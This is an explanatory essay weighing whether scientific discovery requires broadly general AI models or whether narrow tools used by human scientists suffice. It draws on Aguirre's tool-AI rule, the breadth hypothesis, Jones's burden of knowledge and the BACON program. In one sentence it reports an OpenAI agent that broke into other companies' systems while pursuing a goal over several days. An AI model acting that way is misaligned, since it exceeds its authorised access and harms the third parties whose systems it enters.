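# Does scientific discovery need broadly general AI models, or are narrow tools enough?

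## What is in dispute and what the terms mean

Scientists use two kinds of artificial intelligence. One kind is built for a single type of input and output. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The other kind is the large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learns from text on nearly every subject and can try to answer an immunology question, write a computer program or prove a theorem.

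Whether science needs the second form has become a political question because some researchers want governments to stop the development of the most powerful general systems. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told an audience in 2024 that "tool AI" could help cure diseases and address climate change. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt gave the popular version of this argument, saying that people want specific tools that help cure diseases and can do without the rest. Members of the US Congress have since called for a ban on superintelligence,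 according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In the same article, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warns of a loss of control but also predicts that AI could become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field.

Supporters of restricting AI to tools promise that the medicines and materials will still arrive, perhaps somewhat later. That holds only if tools can do the work that produces discoveries, or can help human scientists do it, and opponents doubt that they can. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* warns that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design the vaccine against it, so banning that AI would take away the vaccine too. Both camps are making a claim about how discovery works, usually without much argument for it.

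### The stages of research

Research has five stages: choosing a question, proposing an answer, designing a test, running it and interpreting the result, which usually raises the next question. Ross King, whose group built two of the first robot scientists, describes much the same loop in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) and adds that any break in it turns a system back into a tool. By that definition, AlphaFold is a tool, because people posed its problem, chose its training data and decided what would count as success.

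*A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) divides the process differently, into six stages that include literature review, experimental execution and paper writing. It groups framing the problem and searching for a hypothesis under "idea generation". It is better to keep those two separate, because a system can be very good at answering questions without being able to tell which ones are worth asking.

The second stage is hypothesis generation, which means proposing an explanation, mechanism, construction or treatment that nobody has yet tested. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the reasoning behind it abduction. According to *Abduction Without a Body* (2026), he held that it is the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas. Deduction derives what must follow from existing premises, induction estimates how probable a generalisation is, and abduction proposes something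 that would explain a puzzling observation. *HALO* (2026), a study of how medicinal chemists and AI might reason together, divides abduction into three steps: observing the phenomena, finding patterns in them, and recombining the patterns into a new hypothesis.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) labels the steps in AI agents' working records. It counts any revisable claim about the answer as a hypothesis, even "It seems that the answer can be X", but not a restatement of the task. A test is any action that seeks new information to evaluate such a claim, including a database lookup. By this standard, language models routinely generate hypotheses. The dispute is over good hypotheses, meaning ones that are new, survive testing and matter if true.

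Cross-disciplinary synthesis is the use of a result or method from one field to answer a question in another. It can happen at any stage (a borrowed instrument, a borrowed statistical test), but the argument about AI is mostly about synthesis at the proposing stage. One variety is literature-based discovery, which looks for an unstated link between two bodies of published work through shared concepts. King retells its founding case, in which Don Swanson proposed in 1986 that fish oil was connected to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through papers on blood viscosity. No publication had connected the two before. A distant analogy is a looser kind of link that maps one problem onto another with the same relations but entirely different subject matter. Simulated annealing, a way of searching for good solutions that copies the slow cooling of metal, came from a distant analogy.

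### Breadth, scale and autonomy

People who argue about "general" AI may mean breadth, scale or autonomy. Breadth is how many fields a model covers. Scale is how much computation was used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human decisions. A system can be high in one and low in the other two.

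Adam, the first of King's robot scientists, is the clearest case of autonomy. It worked on the genes of baker's yeast. Adam represented its background knowledge of biology and its rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robotics, and revised the hypotheses' probabilities based on the results. King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. Adam had no knowledge outside this small area of biology and dates from the 2000s, well before anyone trained models at today's scale.

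A small language model, by contrast, covers a wide range of subjects, takes little computation to train, and runs only when someone types a question. For its 2025 guidelines on which models count as general-purpose under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission had its experts examine eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training them took from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

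A weather-forecasting model can have scale without breadth or autonomy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists weather forecasting, transcription and image upscaling among the specialised uses for which a model may be trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and still not count as general-purpose. This example is weaker than the other two because that threshold is far below the roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP that models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini series had already used by early 2025. In practice, high scale has mostly gone to broad models, which is one reason people confuse scale with breadth.

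Three further terms describe how broad a system is. A broadly general model, such as a frontier language model, is trained on many fields and can take on tasks nobody built it for. A narrow system, such as AlphaFold, handles one kind of input and output. A specialised model falls between the two. It is a language or multimodal model trained or tuned mainly on one science or on scientific material.

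The word "general" slides between all of these. The Commission treats scale as a sign of breadth: under the criterion in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it generates language, or images or video from text. The Commission does concede exceptions both ways, for large models without much generality and small ones with plenty. Tegmark, interviewed in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, defined AGI as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human, which combines breadth with skill, while what alarmed him was an OpenAI agent that had spent four and a half days pursuing a goal and broken into other companies' systems along the way. That is autonomy. King calls an AI scientist "more general" than an automated laboratory and means something else again, namely that it covers more of the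 research loop. (King also uses "scale" for the number of hypotheses, experiments and laboratories a system coordinates, which has nothing to do with training.)

Conflating these terms makes the evidence hard to interpret. Suppose a frontier language model suggests a drug target that a small biology model missed. The frontier model knew more fields, but it also had perhaps a thousand times the training compute and may have run for hours in a loop, searching papers and criticising its own drafts. Reporting that "the general model won" doesn't identify which of these made the difference, and a law could restrict any one of them without restricting the others. It is just as easy to conclude too much from a narrow system's success. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can solve a very hard problem once people have specified it, but this leaves open who or what does the specifying.

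King proposes reporting autonomy separately from capability, generality and scale. The survey grades autonomy from level 0, an ordinary calculation on request, to level 5, a system that finds important problems by itself and invents new concepts and methods. At level 3, a system runs its own experiments on a question that people have set. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) uses its own scale. At its second level, the agent carries out whole stages of a project while the researcher still supplies the direction and the initial hypothesis. Much of what people call tool AI for science is at this level.

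### What a tools-only rule would permit

Tool AI is AI that stays under human control because its makers limit its breadth, capability or autonomy, so that it never has high levels of all three. The most detailed proposal for a rule requiring such limits comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep The Future Human, he argues that science would lose little under this rule and could wait for the remaining benefits.

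Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long, consequential tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and can learn more. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that are strong in all three, and the requirements get stricter as a system comes closer to that combination. In the table below, a "safety case" is a documented argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

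| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A weak, narrow, passive program | Nothing | Nothing |
| One property | AlphaFold (intelligence), GPT-4 (generality) | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| Two properties | An expert-level model that answers questions and cannot act | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
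| All three | AGI in the full sense | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed bounds on risk, with an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Anything above the compute caps | | Prohibited | Prohibited |

This scheme permits breadth by itself. Keep The Future Human lists general but passive "oracles" among the permitted systems, along with general systems at human level and composites that join several limited components under human supervision. A researcher could still put questions to a model trained on all of chemistry and medicine. The scheme is much more permissive than the slogan about specific tools for specific diseases, and an argument that science needs breadth is an objection to it only if science also needs that breadth together with expert skill and autonomy. Narrowness also doesn't guarantee a low tier. Aguirre would probably move an expert virology system to a higher tier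 even if it were narrow and passive.

The rule may permit fewer passive systems than it appears to, though. Its definition of strong autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, and Aguirre admits that it is hard to build a very general and capable model that doesn't fit this description. Developers now routinely run their best language models as agents. A strict reading of the definition could put most of those models in the row for all three properties, however a scientist intends to use them. Which models scientists could still use under the rule depends heavily on how a regulator reads the clause about systems that could easily be made autonomous, and Aguirre does not settle that question.

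A training compute cap is a legal limit on the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Aguirre would start it at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any system had used when he proposed it, and would add a limit on running speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He estimates that a model needs very roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does, so the speed limit allows ten thousand times that or more. Regulators could lower both limits if better algorithms achieved the same results with less compute. The training total for a model tuned for biology would include the compute used to train the model it started from, and the total for a small model trained on a large one's outputs would include the large one's compute, so developers could not get under the cap by shrinking a forbidden model into a specialized one.

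A cap on computation limits a model's scale. It limits breadth only to the extent that a model needs more computation to learn more fields well. The Commission's reference models used less than a thousandth of Aguirre's training limit, and a model of that size can already discuss most sciences, though not deeply. Whether shallow knowledge of many fields helps discovery is a separate question that a FLOP threshold can't settle.

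### Where the two sides part

Those who think discovery needs broadly general models and those who think tools will do disagree on five questions.

1. Do important discoveries mostly come from joining distant fields, or from deep work within one?
2. Can a narrow system propose something really new, or can it only search a space that people have laid out for it?
3. How far does research allow decomposition, that is, splitting into smaller tasks that people or machines can do and judge separately, each with a checker (a proof assistant, a simulation, an assay) that scores a proposed answer cheaply?
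4. Does breadth itself improve a model's scientific work, once one allows for its scale and autonomy?
5. Is science short of ideas in the first place, or do experiments, data and clinical trials set the pace?

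## The case that discovery needs broadly general models

Computer scientists made part of the argument for broad models in the 1980s, when AI programs ran on hand-written rules. Economists who study growth added another part over the next two decades. The version below combines both with recent writing about AI agents.

1. Nobody can say in advance which knowledge a research problem will need, so a system that knows one field will sometimes lack the piece that matters.
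2. New ideas are combinations of old ones, and there are now far more old ones than any human scientist can learn.
3. Most sciences have no large, uniform dataset for training a narrow system, so progress there has to come from reasoning over scattered and unreliable evidence.
4. Choosing a problem and making sense of an odd result are open-ended tasks that come with no score. Developers can't train a system on them directly, so a machine will do them well only if it generalises from everything else it has learned.

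If all four hold, narrow systems will leave gaps in research that human specialists cannot fill, and only a broadly general model can.

### Knowledge nobody expected to need

The first premise comes from Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), two pioneers of expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of if-then rules. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* starts from the conviction that a program performs well mainly because of what it knows about its own domain, which favours narrow tools. Feigenbaum's program Dendral worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds, mass spectrometry and basic chemistry cut these to about a million, and rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data left one.

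Narrow programs failed abruptly when a case fell outside their knowledge. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People's performance declines more gradually because they can fall back on other knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then picture the circuit as plumbing and look for a leak, then remember what was wrong the last time the car broke down. According to the breadth hypothesis, intelligent performance in unexpected situations often depends on falling back on more general knowledge or on an analogy to specific knowledge from a distant domain.

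Lenat and Feigenbaum also explained why distant analogies should work. Different parts of the world share causes, so two things that look alike in a few unexplained ways may well be alike in others. The method works only if there are neither too many kinds of cause nor too few, new situations come up fairly often but are only moderately new, and closeness of subject is a poor guide to relevance. For science, the argument rests mostly on the last condition, because if relevance did follow subject matter, developers could give a biology model all of biology and nothing else.

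Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that connecting many narrow systems would not solve the problem, because each expert system simplifies the world in its own way and the simplifications don't fit together. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would see that the machine still works for large parts, while small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program can't adapt, because it doesn't represent the base plate in that much detail. They thought connecting hundreds of such programs would require nearly all the common knowledge that people share. The same objection applies to the composites of limited components that Aguirre's proposal allows, although human supervisors could supply much of the missing knowledge.

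The two men admitted that their evidence was thin, and wrote that with more they would have called the idea a principle rather than a hypothesis. They relied partly on AM and Eurisko, two of Lenat's programs that explored mathematics and other domains from a small set of concepts and then stopped making discoveries. Lenat's remedy was to write down about a million pieces of common knowledge by hand. He spent about four decades on that project, Cyc, and never got the general intelligence he wanted, so a huge collection of everyday facts is evidently not enough. Language models acquired their breadth by learning from text instead, and they allow a much better test of the hypothesis than anything that existed in 1987.

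### Recombination and the burden of knowledge

Economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models how ideas are produced on an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates plant varieties. Researchers combine existing ideas into new ones, which they can then combine in turn. On this account, the number of ideas one mind can hold matters a great deal, and the trend for human minds is unfavourable.

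Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the fact that people begin life knowing little and learn at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must either study longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or specialize more narrowly, which makes them dependent on colleagues. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

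US patents from 1975 to 1999 fit this account. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, though the sample was not random. Inventors who worked alone became steadily less likely to change fields between patents. Teamwork and specialisation were also greater where knowledge was deeper, which Jones measured by the size of the tree of earlier patents behind each new one.

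*Against the burden of knowledge* disputes that this burden is what slows progress. It offers other explanations, such as growing barriers between an idea and a finished product, or scientific institutions that waste their resources. These explanations challenge the claim that knowledge itself makes ideas harder to find. They cast less doubt on the observation that inventors have specialised, and the case for broad models needs only that observation.

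Jones also noted in 2008 that a machine can easily change owners, whereas a person's knowledge can't pass to someone else without years of training. This supports the case for general models, because a trained model's expertise can be copied. Once a developer has trained a model in chemistry and immunology, every copy has expertise in both. A team of human specialists can also pool their knowledge, as the microprocessor shows, but somebody first has to realise which specialist to call.

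Yuan Cao, a former Google DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, raises a deeper objection to the idea that discovery is recombination. In an interview in 虎嗅网's *AI for Science爆发* (2026), he argues that AI can rearrange the representations it already has but cannot abstract a new concept, such as "number" or "force", from particular things. He suspects that no computer program could. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes a similar point about James Clerk Maxwell, whose four equations replaced a patchwork of separate laws and also implied the existence of waves that nobody had detected. Asimov Press argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted those measurements perfectly and never found radio. If this is right, breadth gives a model more material to rearrange, but neither general nor narrow systems can make the greatest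 discoveries. However, Cao's claim about what is computable is only a suspicion, and it goes well beyond the evidence.

### Counting the pairs

A small calculation shows why breadth looks so valuable if ideas are combinations. Take ten fields with 1,000 concepts each, 10,000 concepts in all.

| Pairs of concepts | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 | 49,995,000 |
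| Both concepts in one field | 10 × (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) | 4,995,000 |
| Concepts in two different fields | 49,995,000 − 4,995,000 | 45,000,000 |

About 90 percent of the pairs, or 45 million, combine concepts from different fields. Ten models that each cover a single field cannot form any of these pairs, however good each model is, while one model that covers all ten fields can form every one. The cross-field share grows with the number of fields (roughly 1 − 1/k for k equal fields) and with the number of concepts in a combination, reaching 99 percent for combinations of three. Lenat and Feigenbaum used the same arithmetic to note that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs, though they called this an oversimplification.

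The reply is that nearly all of these pairs are worthless. Suppose one cross-field pair in a million deserves a scientist's time, so that 45 are good. A filter that keeps all 45 and rejects 99 percent of the rest still passes about 450,000 worthless pairs, or ten thousand for every good one. Improving the filter would then do far more for science than adding an eleventh field. Weitzman himself thought the ultimate limit to growth lay less in people's capacity to generate potential ideas than in their capacity to process an abundance of them into usable form.

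Failed candidates matter more when each test is expensive. Where a computer can verify a candidate at almost no cost, as in mathematics and program search, scientists can tolerate many failures. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative.

The value of the extra pairs also depends on how good the rare best ones are. Charles Jones's later growth theory combines Weitzman's combinations with the idea that researchers draw ideas from a distribution of quality, where the upper tail matters most. In the ten-field example, suppose cross-field pairs are on average as good as the others. If quality follows an exponential distribution, very good ideas are extremely rare, and the best of N draws is expected to be about (ln N + 0.58) times the average. Using all the pairs instead of only the within-field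 ones gives ten times as many draws, but raises the expected best idea only from 16.0 to 18.3 times the average, a gain of 14 percent. If the tail is heavier, so that the chance of an idea being better than x falls as 1/x², the quality of the best idea grows with the square root of N, and the same extra pairs make it about three times as good. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth for cross-field ideas, so the 90 percent figure is a poor guide to how much science a narrow model would miss.

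There is a good argument, however, for using broad models to filter ideas. Judging whether a concept from metallurgy is useful to an immunologist takes some knowledge of both fields. Single-field models lack that knowledge, and after several decades of specialisation, so do most people. This judgement is unnecessary when ideas can be tested quickly and automatically, but when each test takes months, a broad model that could rank the candidates sensibly would be more useful than one that only generated them.

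### Sciences without a Protein Data Bank

Eric Schmidt and Suhas Mahesh argue in *AI for science needs reasoning, not just data* (2026) that AlphaFold, the usual example of a narrow system advancing science, is a poor template because the conditions behind its success are so rare. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Mahesh leads AI for science work at Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic venture that Schmidt co-founded.

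DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of roughly 170,000 experimentally measured protein structures. Assembling it took 53 years of international cooperation and an estimated $21 billion of laboratory work, or about $124,000 per structure. Few fields could organise or pay for anything like that. Money alone wouldn't be enough, because most experiments are much less repeatable than protein crystallography, the technique behind most of the data. Their results vary for many reasons: cell lines drift, chemicals contain impurities, and the humidity in the laboratory changes. Collecting data consistent enough for training would require new kinds of measurement. Schmidt and Mahesh make exceptions for weather forecasting, much of genomics and very limited areas of chemistry, but expect other fields to wait decades for such data.

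Working scientists cope with this by combining weak sources of evidence. A biologist looking for a drug target may use simulations of how molecules bind, a few known structures and a handful of laboratory assays, and decide how far to trust each one. Schmidt and Mahesh think that agents built on language models, which they call "inherently generalists", can now do the same. In *The new AI for science is different*, DeWitt, who works in climate science, adds a technical reason why such models need less data. To train a conventional neural network to solve a differential equation, researchers first have to generate many solved examples by another method, and the network then returns approximate answers without an explanation. A reasoning language model can instead write an algorithm or derive a formula that people can check. DeWitt cites an exact solution to a Potts model, a simplified mathematical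 model of a magnet, that researchers found with the help of OpenAI's o3-mini.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from his conversations with people in biotechnology. He expects new drugs to come from simple pattern recognition in enormous biological datasets, supplied by new measuring instruments and robotic laboratories, and he thinks human-like understanding will matter much less. Cheap, uniform data would weaken the premise, since the scarcity that Schmidt and Mahesh describe is partly due to the current cost of measurement. But even Albergotti imagines a chatbot coming up with the studies that the robots carry out.

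The bigger weakness is the assumption that reasoning well requires broad knowledge. Weighing uncertain evidence about drug targets doesn't obviously require knowing astronomy or contract law. AI companies have taken different approaches, according to R&D World's *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind adapt their existing general models for their science products, while OpenAI trained a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for biology and drug research. If a specialised model reasons equally well within its science, scarce data are a reason to use language models over systems like AlphaFold, but don't settle how many fields the model has to know.

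### Tasks that come without a score

Most machine learning needs feedback on how well the system did. A program that plays Go learns from winning and losing, and AlphaFold learned from measured structures. Much of research provides no such feedback. A system that optimises a chemical reaction can learn from the yield, but no number measures whether an unexpected residue in the flask is more interesting than the product, or whether the reaction was worth studying at all. It may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and the result is only one example to learn from.

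In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted two ways of building capable AI. In a task-based approach, developers train or design a system separately for each task. In a generalisation-based approach, they train a system on some tasks and it can then do new ones with little or no further training. GPT-3, for example, was trained to predict text but could also translate and answer questions. Ngo thought task-based training would struggle with jobs like running a company, which involve a vast range of situations, feedback that takes months or years, and few examples to learn from. Leading a research programme has all these features. On this view, if a machine ever acquires scientific judgement, it will do so as people do, by applying what it learned elsewhere.

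That may well be right about how a machine would have to learn the skill, but it doesn't show that any machine has learned it. No general artificial scientist can yet choose an important question, devise an unfamiliar experiment and know whether the answer matters, according to Hindustan Times' *AI changing biology but it won’t cure all diseases*. Cao says that AI lacks the "taste" to pose good scientific questions and leaves that job to people. So the premise can also support the case for narrow tools. If judgement is what machines do worst, human scientists might keep it and hand the tasks with clear scores to narrow tools. Believers in broad models then have to rely on the burden of knowledge argument, that human specialists increasingly see too little of science to judge well on their own.

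### What Amodei and Hassabis expect for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the most ambitious version of the case. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, he predicts AI that can "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do" and so compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He asks readers to imagine a virtual biologist that designs experiments and invents techniques, rather than just a method of data analysis. He calls the result "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, working at the level of Nobel laureates across biology, mathematics, engineering and other fields. In February 2026 he said he was 90 percent confident that this would exist within ten years.

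Amodei's AI, which would work as a biologist directing other biologists, needs much more than breadth. It also has expert skill and acts with little supervision, which puts it in Aguirre's most restricted class. The breadth hypothesis and the pair count justify far less, since a passive model that knew every field would satisfy both. The case conflicts directly with a tools-only rule only because it also calls for AI to run the research, at many times human speed.

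The position of Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is less clear. He says he founded the company to create "the ultimate tool for science", and wanted "to understand what’s going on here in the universe", according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. That ambition isn't limited to one field. Yet he and his team called AlphaFold, a narrow system, the template for accelerating all of science. Schmidt and Mahesh quote that claim and disagree with it. Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, uses an updated relative of AlphaFold 3 and has 17 candidate molecules under development.

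DeepMind has since moved from systems that solve defined puzzles, such as protein folding, to open-ended agents that generate hypotheses, according to Pushmeet Kohli's (2026) account of his research there. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes these agents as drawing on existing specialist models for proteins and materials. The general model takes over part of the scientist's role and uses the narrow systems as tools.

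## The case that narrow tools and human scientists are enough

The alternative to broadly general models is for human scientists to keep their role and use better narrow tools. The case for this depends on whether research can be divided into tasks that narrow tools do well, and whether people are good enough at the rest. It doesn't require showing that a tool such as a protein predictor could run a laboratory.

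### Discovery as ordinary problem solving

The idea that discovery breaks down this way owes a lot to Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. The philosopher Karl Popper had held that there is no logic of discovery, and that philosophers should study how scientists test theories. Simon's *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) opens by remarking that it was odd for Popper to say this near the start of a book called *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*.

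In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Simon argued that scientists find theories much as chess players find moves and doctors reach diagnoses. All three search a huge space of possibilities using heuristics, rules of thumb that point to the more promising parts. Scientists also search this way for experiments, instruments and problems. Simon thought that "insight" was just the recognition of something familiar, and that science could do without words like "genius" or define them in equally ordinary terms. If he was right, a machine with suitable rules could make discoveries without a general mind. Simon and his colleagues tried to show this by writing programs that repeated famous discoveries.

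### How BACON recovered Kepler's third law

The best known of these programs is BACON, which Pat Langley began in the 1970s and developed with Simon and Gary Bradshaw. One of its first successes was rediscovering Kepler's third law, that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun.

*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes BACON's basic rules, which are very simple. If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. It treats each result as a new quantity and applies the same rules again until it finds one that stays constant. *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data* (Miller and Banerjee, 2025) gives the calculation for three invented planets, where D is distance and P is period.

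| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D²/P² | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.111 | 1 |

1. D and P rise together, so the program divides them and gets D/P.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P.
3. D²/P rises with D, but dividing by D would only give D/P again. It also rises with P, so the program divides by P and gets D²/P².
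4. D²/P² falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them. The result, D³/P², is 1 for every planet, and the search ends.

BACON found Kepler's third law with no astronomy built into the program, and people can find it in much the same way. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which 14 people were given real planetary distances and periods without being told what the numbers were. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to BACON's.

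BACON could also introduce quantities that nobody had given it. *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, 1982) describes a version of Ohm's experiment in which the program received only the names of three batteries and three wires, plus the current for each pairing. With battery A, the currents through the three wires were 3.48, 4.88 and 3.06. BACON assigned these numbers to the wires as a new property. With battery B, every current was 1.144 times the wire's number, and with battery C it was 1.600 times, so BACON also gave each battery a number. Physicists call the wires' property conductance and the batteries' property voltage.

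That is only weak evidence against Yuan Cao's suspicion that no program can abstract a new concept from particular things, because the researchers had already calculated the currents from Ohm's law, and a new column in a table is a much smaller achievement than Maxwell's idea of a field.

Work on BACON also suggests that narrow tools can be useful when data are scarce. Miller and Banerjee rebuilt the program and compared it with PySR, a modern program that searches for formulas. On a small, noisy dataset for the gas law, their version was about ten times as accurate. On 27 data points for Ohm's law, PySR found the right form of equation only when there was no noise. PySR did better on larger and noisier datasets. Neither program is a broadly general model, so the comparison doesn't test whether breadth helps, but it does show that a narrow system can sometimes work without a dataset like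 the Protein Data Bank. It doesn't address the difficulty that Schmidt and Mahesh describe, of experiments whose results vary for a dozen unrecorded reasons.

### What people had already supplied

The standard objection to BACON is that people had already done the hard part when they chose distance and period as the quantities to compare and supposed that a single formula might connect them. Langley and Zytkow state that the program takes its variables as input. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) reports that a later version, BACON.6, also needed the user to list the forms that a law might take.

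Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, presses the objection using the history of optics and astronomy. For the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water or glass, BACON's creators told one version of the program to look at the sines of the angles. Heeffer thinks this gave the discovery away. He also points out that the three invented planets fit a different formula equally well:

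P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10

This is less damaging than it looks, because a curve of this kind can fit any three such points. Data from one more planet would be enough to tell the two formulas apart. At a distance of 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69.

His example from refraction is harder to answer. For centuries the main authority on refraction was a set of tables by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. His angles of refraction for light passing from air into water fit (33k − k²)/4 exactly, where k is the angle of incidence in tens of degrees. A program looking for regularities in those figures could have stopped at this formula, which is wrong. The figures fit it because somebody had adjusted them to make each step half a degree smaller than the last. Kepler, working from a later version of the table, noticed the pattern and concluded that the table's author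 had tampered with the measurements. To reach that conclusion, he needed to know something about how people made such tables, as well as the numbers in them.

In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) called Kepler's third law a product of "pure Baconian induction", meaning that Kepler found it from the data alone. Heeffer disagrees. Kepler believed that God had ordered the planets by geometry and musical harmony, and he usually started with a proportion and then checked it against observations. Nobody knows exactly how he reached the third law, but by then he had been working on Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years. In an experiment, four of 14 people found the formula when given the two relevant columns of data, which suggests that choosing those columns was a large part of Kepler's achievement.

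The objection weakens Simon's theory of discovery more than the case for tools. Simon wanted to explain the whole process, whereas a supporter of tools can agree that people should choose the variables and let the program find the equation. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves described the step from data to laws as only part of discovery. In 1984 the group had four separate programs for different parts of chemistry and physics: BACON for numerical laws, GLAUBER for qualitative patterns (such as acids reacting with alkalis to form salts), STAHL for working out what substances contain, and DALTON for models of molecular structure. The researchers hoped to connect them but had not yet done so. *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990) argues that Simon also neglected the social side of discovery, which a team of human scientists would keep.

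Simon's stories about his own research raise a different problem. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities. According to economic theory, officials should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They didn't, and he realised that they couldn't, because nobody knew how to weigh one benefit against the other. He asked how people decide in such conditions, which led to his theory of bounded rationality. He wrote that the officials' behaviour would have seemed entirely natural to him if he hadn't been trained in economics.

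Simon later noticed that word frequencies and city sizes follow similar laws. In a typical book, about half of the different words occur once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times, which fits the formula 1/(i(i + 1)) for the share of words that occur i times. He explained both patterns with one model of a random process. These discoveries may well be examples of heuristic search, as he claimed, but Simon knew several fields. Discovery could be a form of search and still require broad knowledge.

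### Services, instruments and composites

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to keep broad knowledge without building a general agent. He suggested thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task. In a research project, one service might survey the literature, another might propose molecules and a third might criticise the proposals, while people decide what to pursue. The collection could be extremely capable, and could even help to develop new services, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

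In Drexler's model, a service can know about things outside its task. A translation system has to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but its job is still to translate. Similarly, a system that suggests explanations for an odd laboratory result could draw on every science, but its job would end with those suggestions. The model is therefore consistent with much of what Lenat and Feigenbaum said about unexpected knowledge, except that the system with the knowledge doesn't also have to run the project.

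Anthony Aguirre puts more weight on the scientists. In Keep The Future Human, he writes that "to do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because there are nuclear physicists already. He points to the millions of people whose abilities AI could bring out, whereas Amodei imagines a data centre full of geniuses. Biologists and chemists want powerful tools and would use them well. Aguirre expects that if governments closed off the route to ever larger models, companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised.

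He also thinks a composite system can be general even if none of its parts is. It would combine AI models with ordinary software, arranged so that people could follow what the components were doing. Some components might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI, and only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. For example, a chemist might use a protein predictor, a simulation of how molecules bind and a program that plans syntheses, and decide after each step what to do next.

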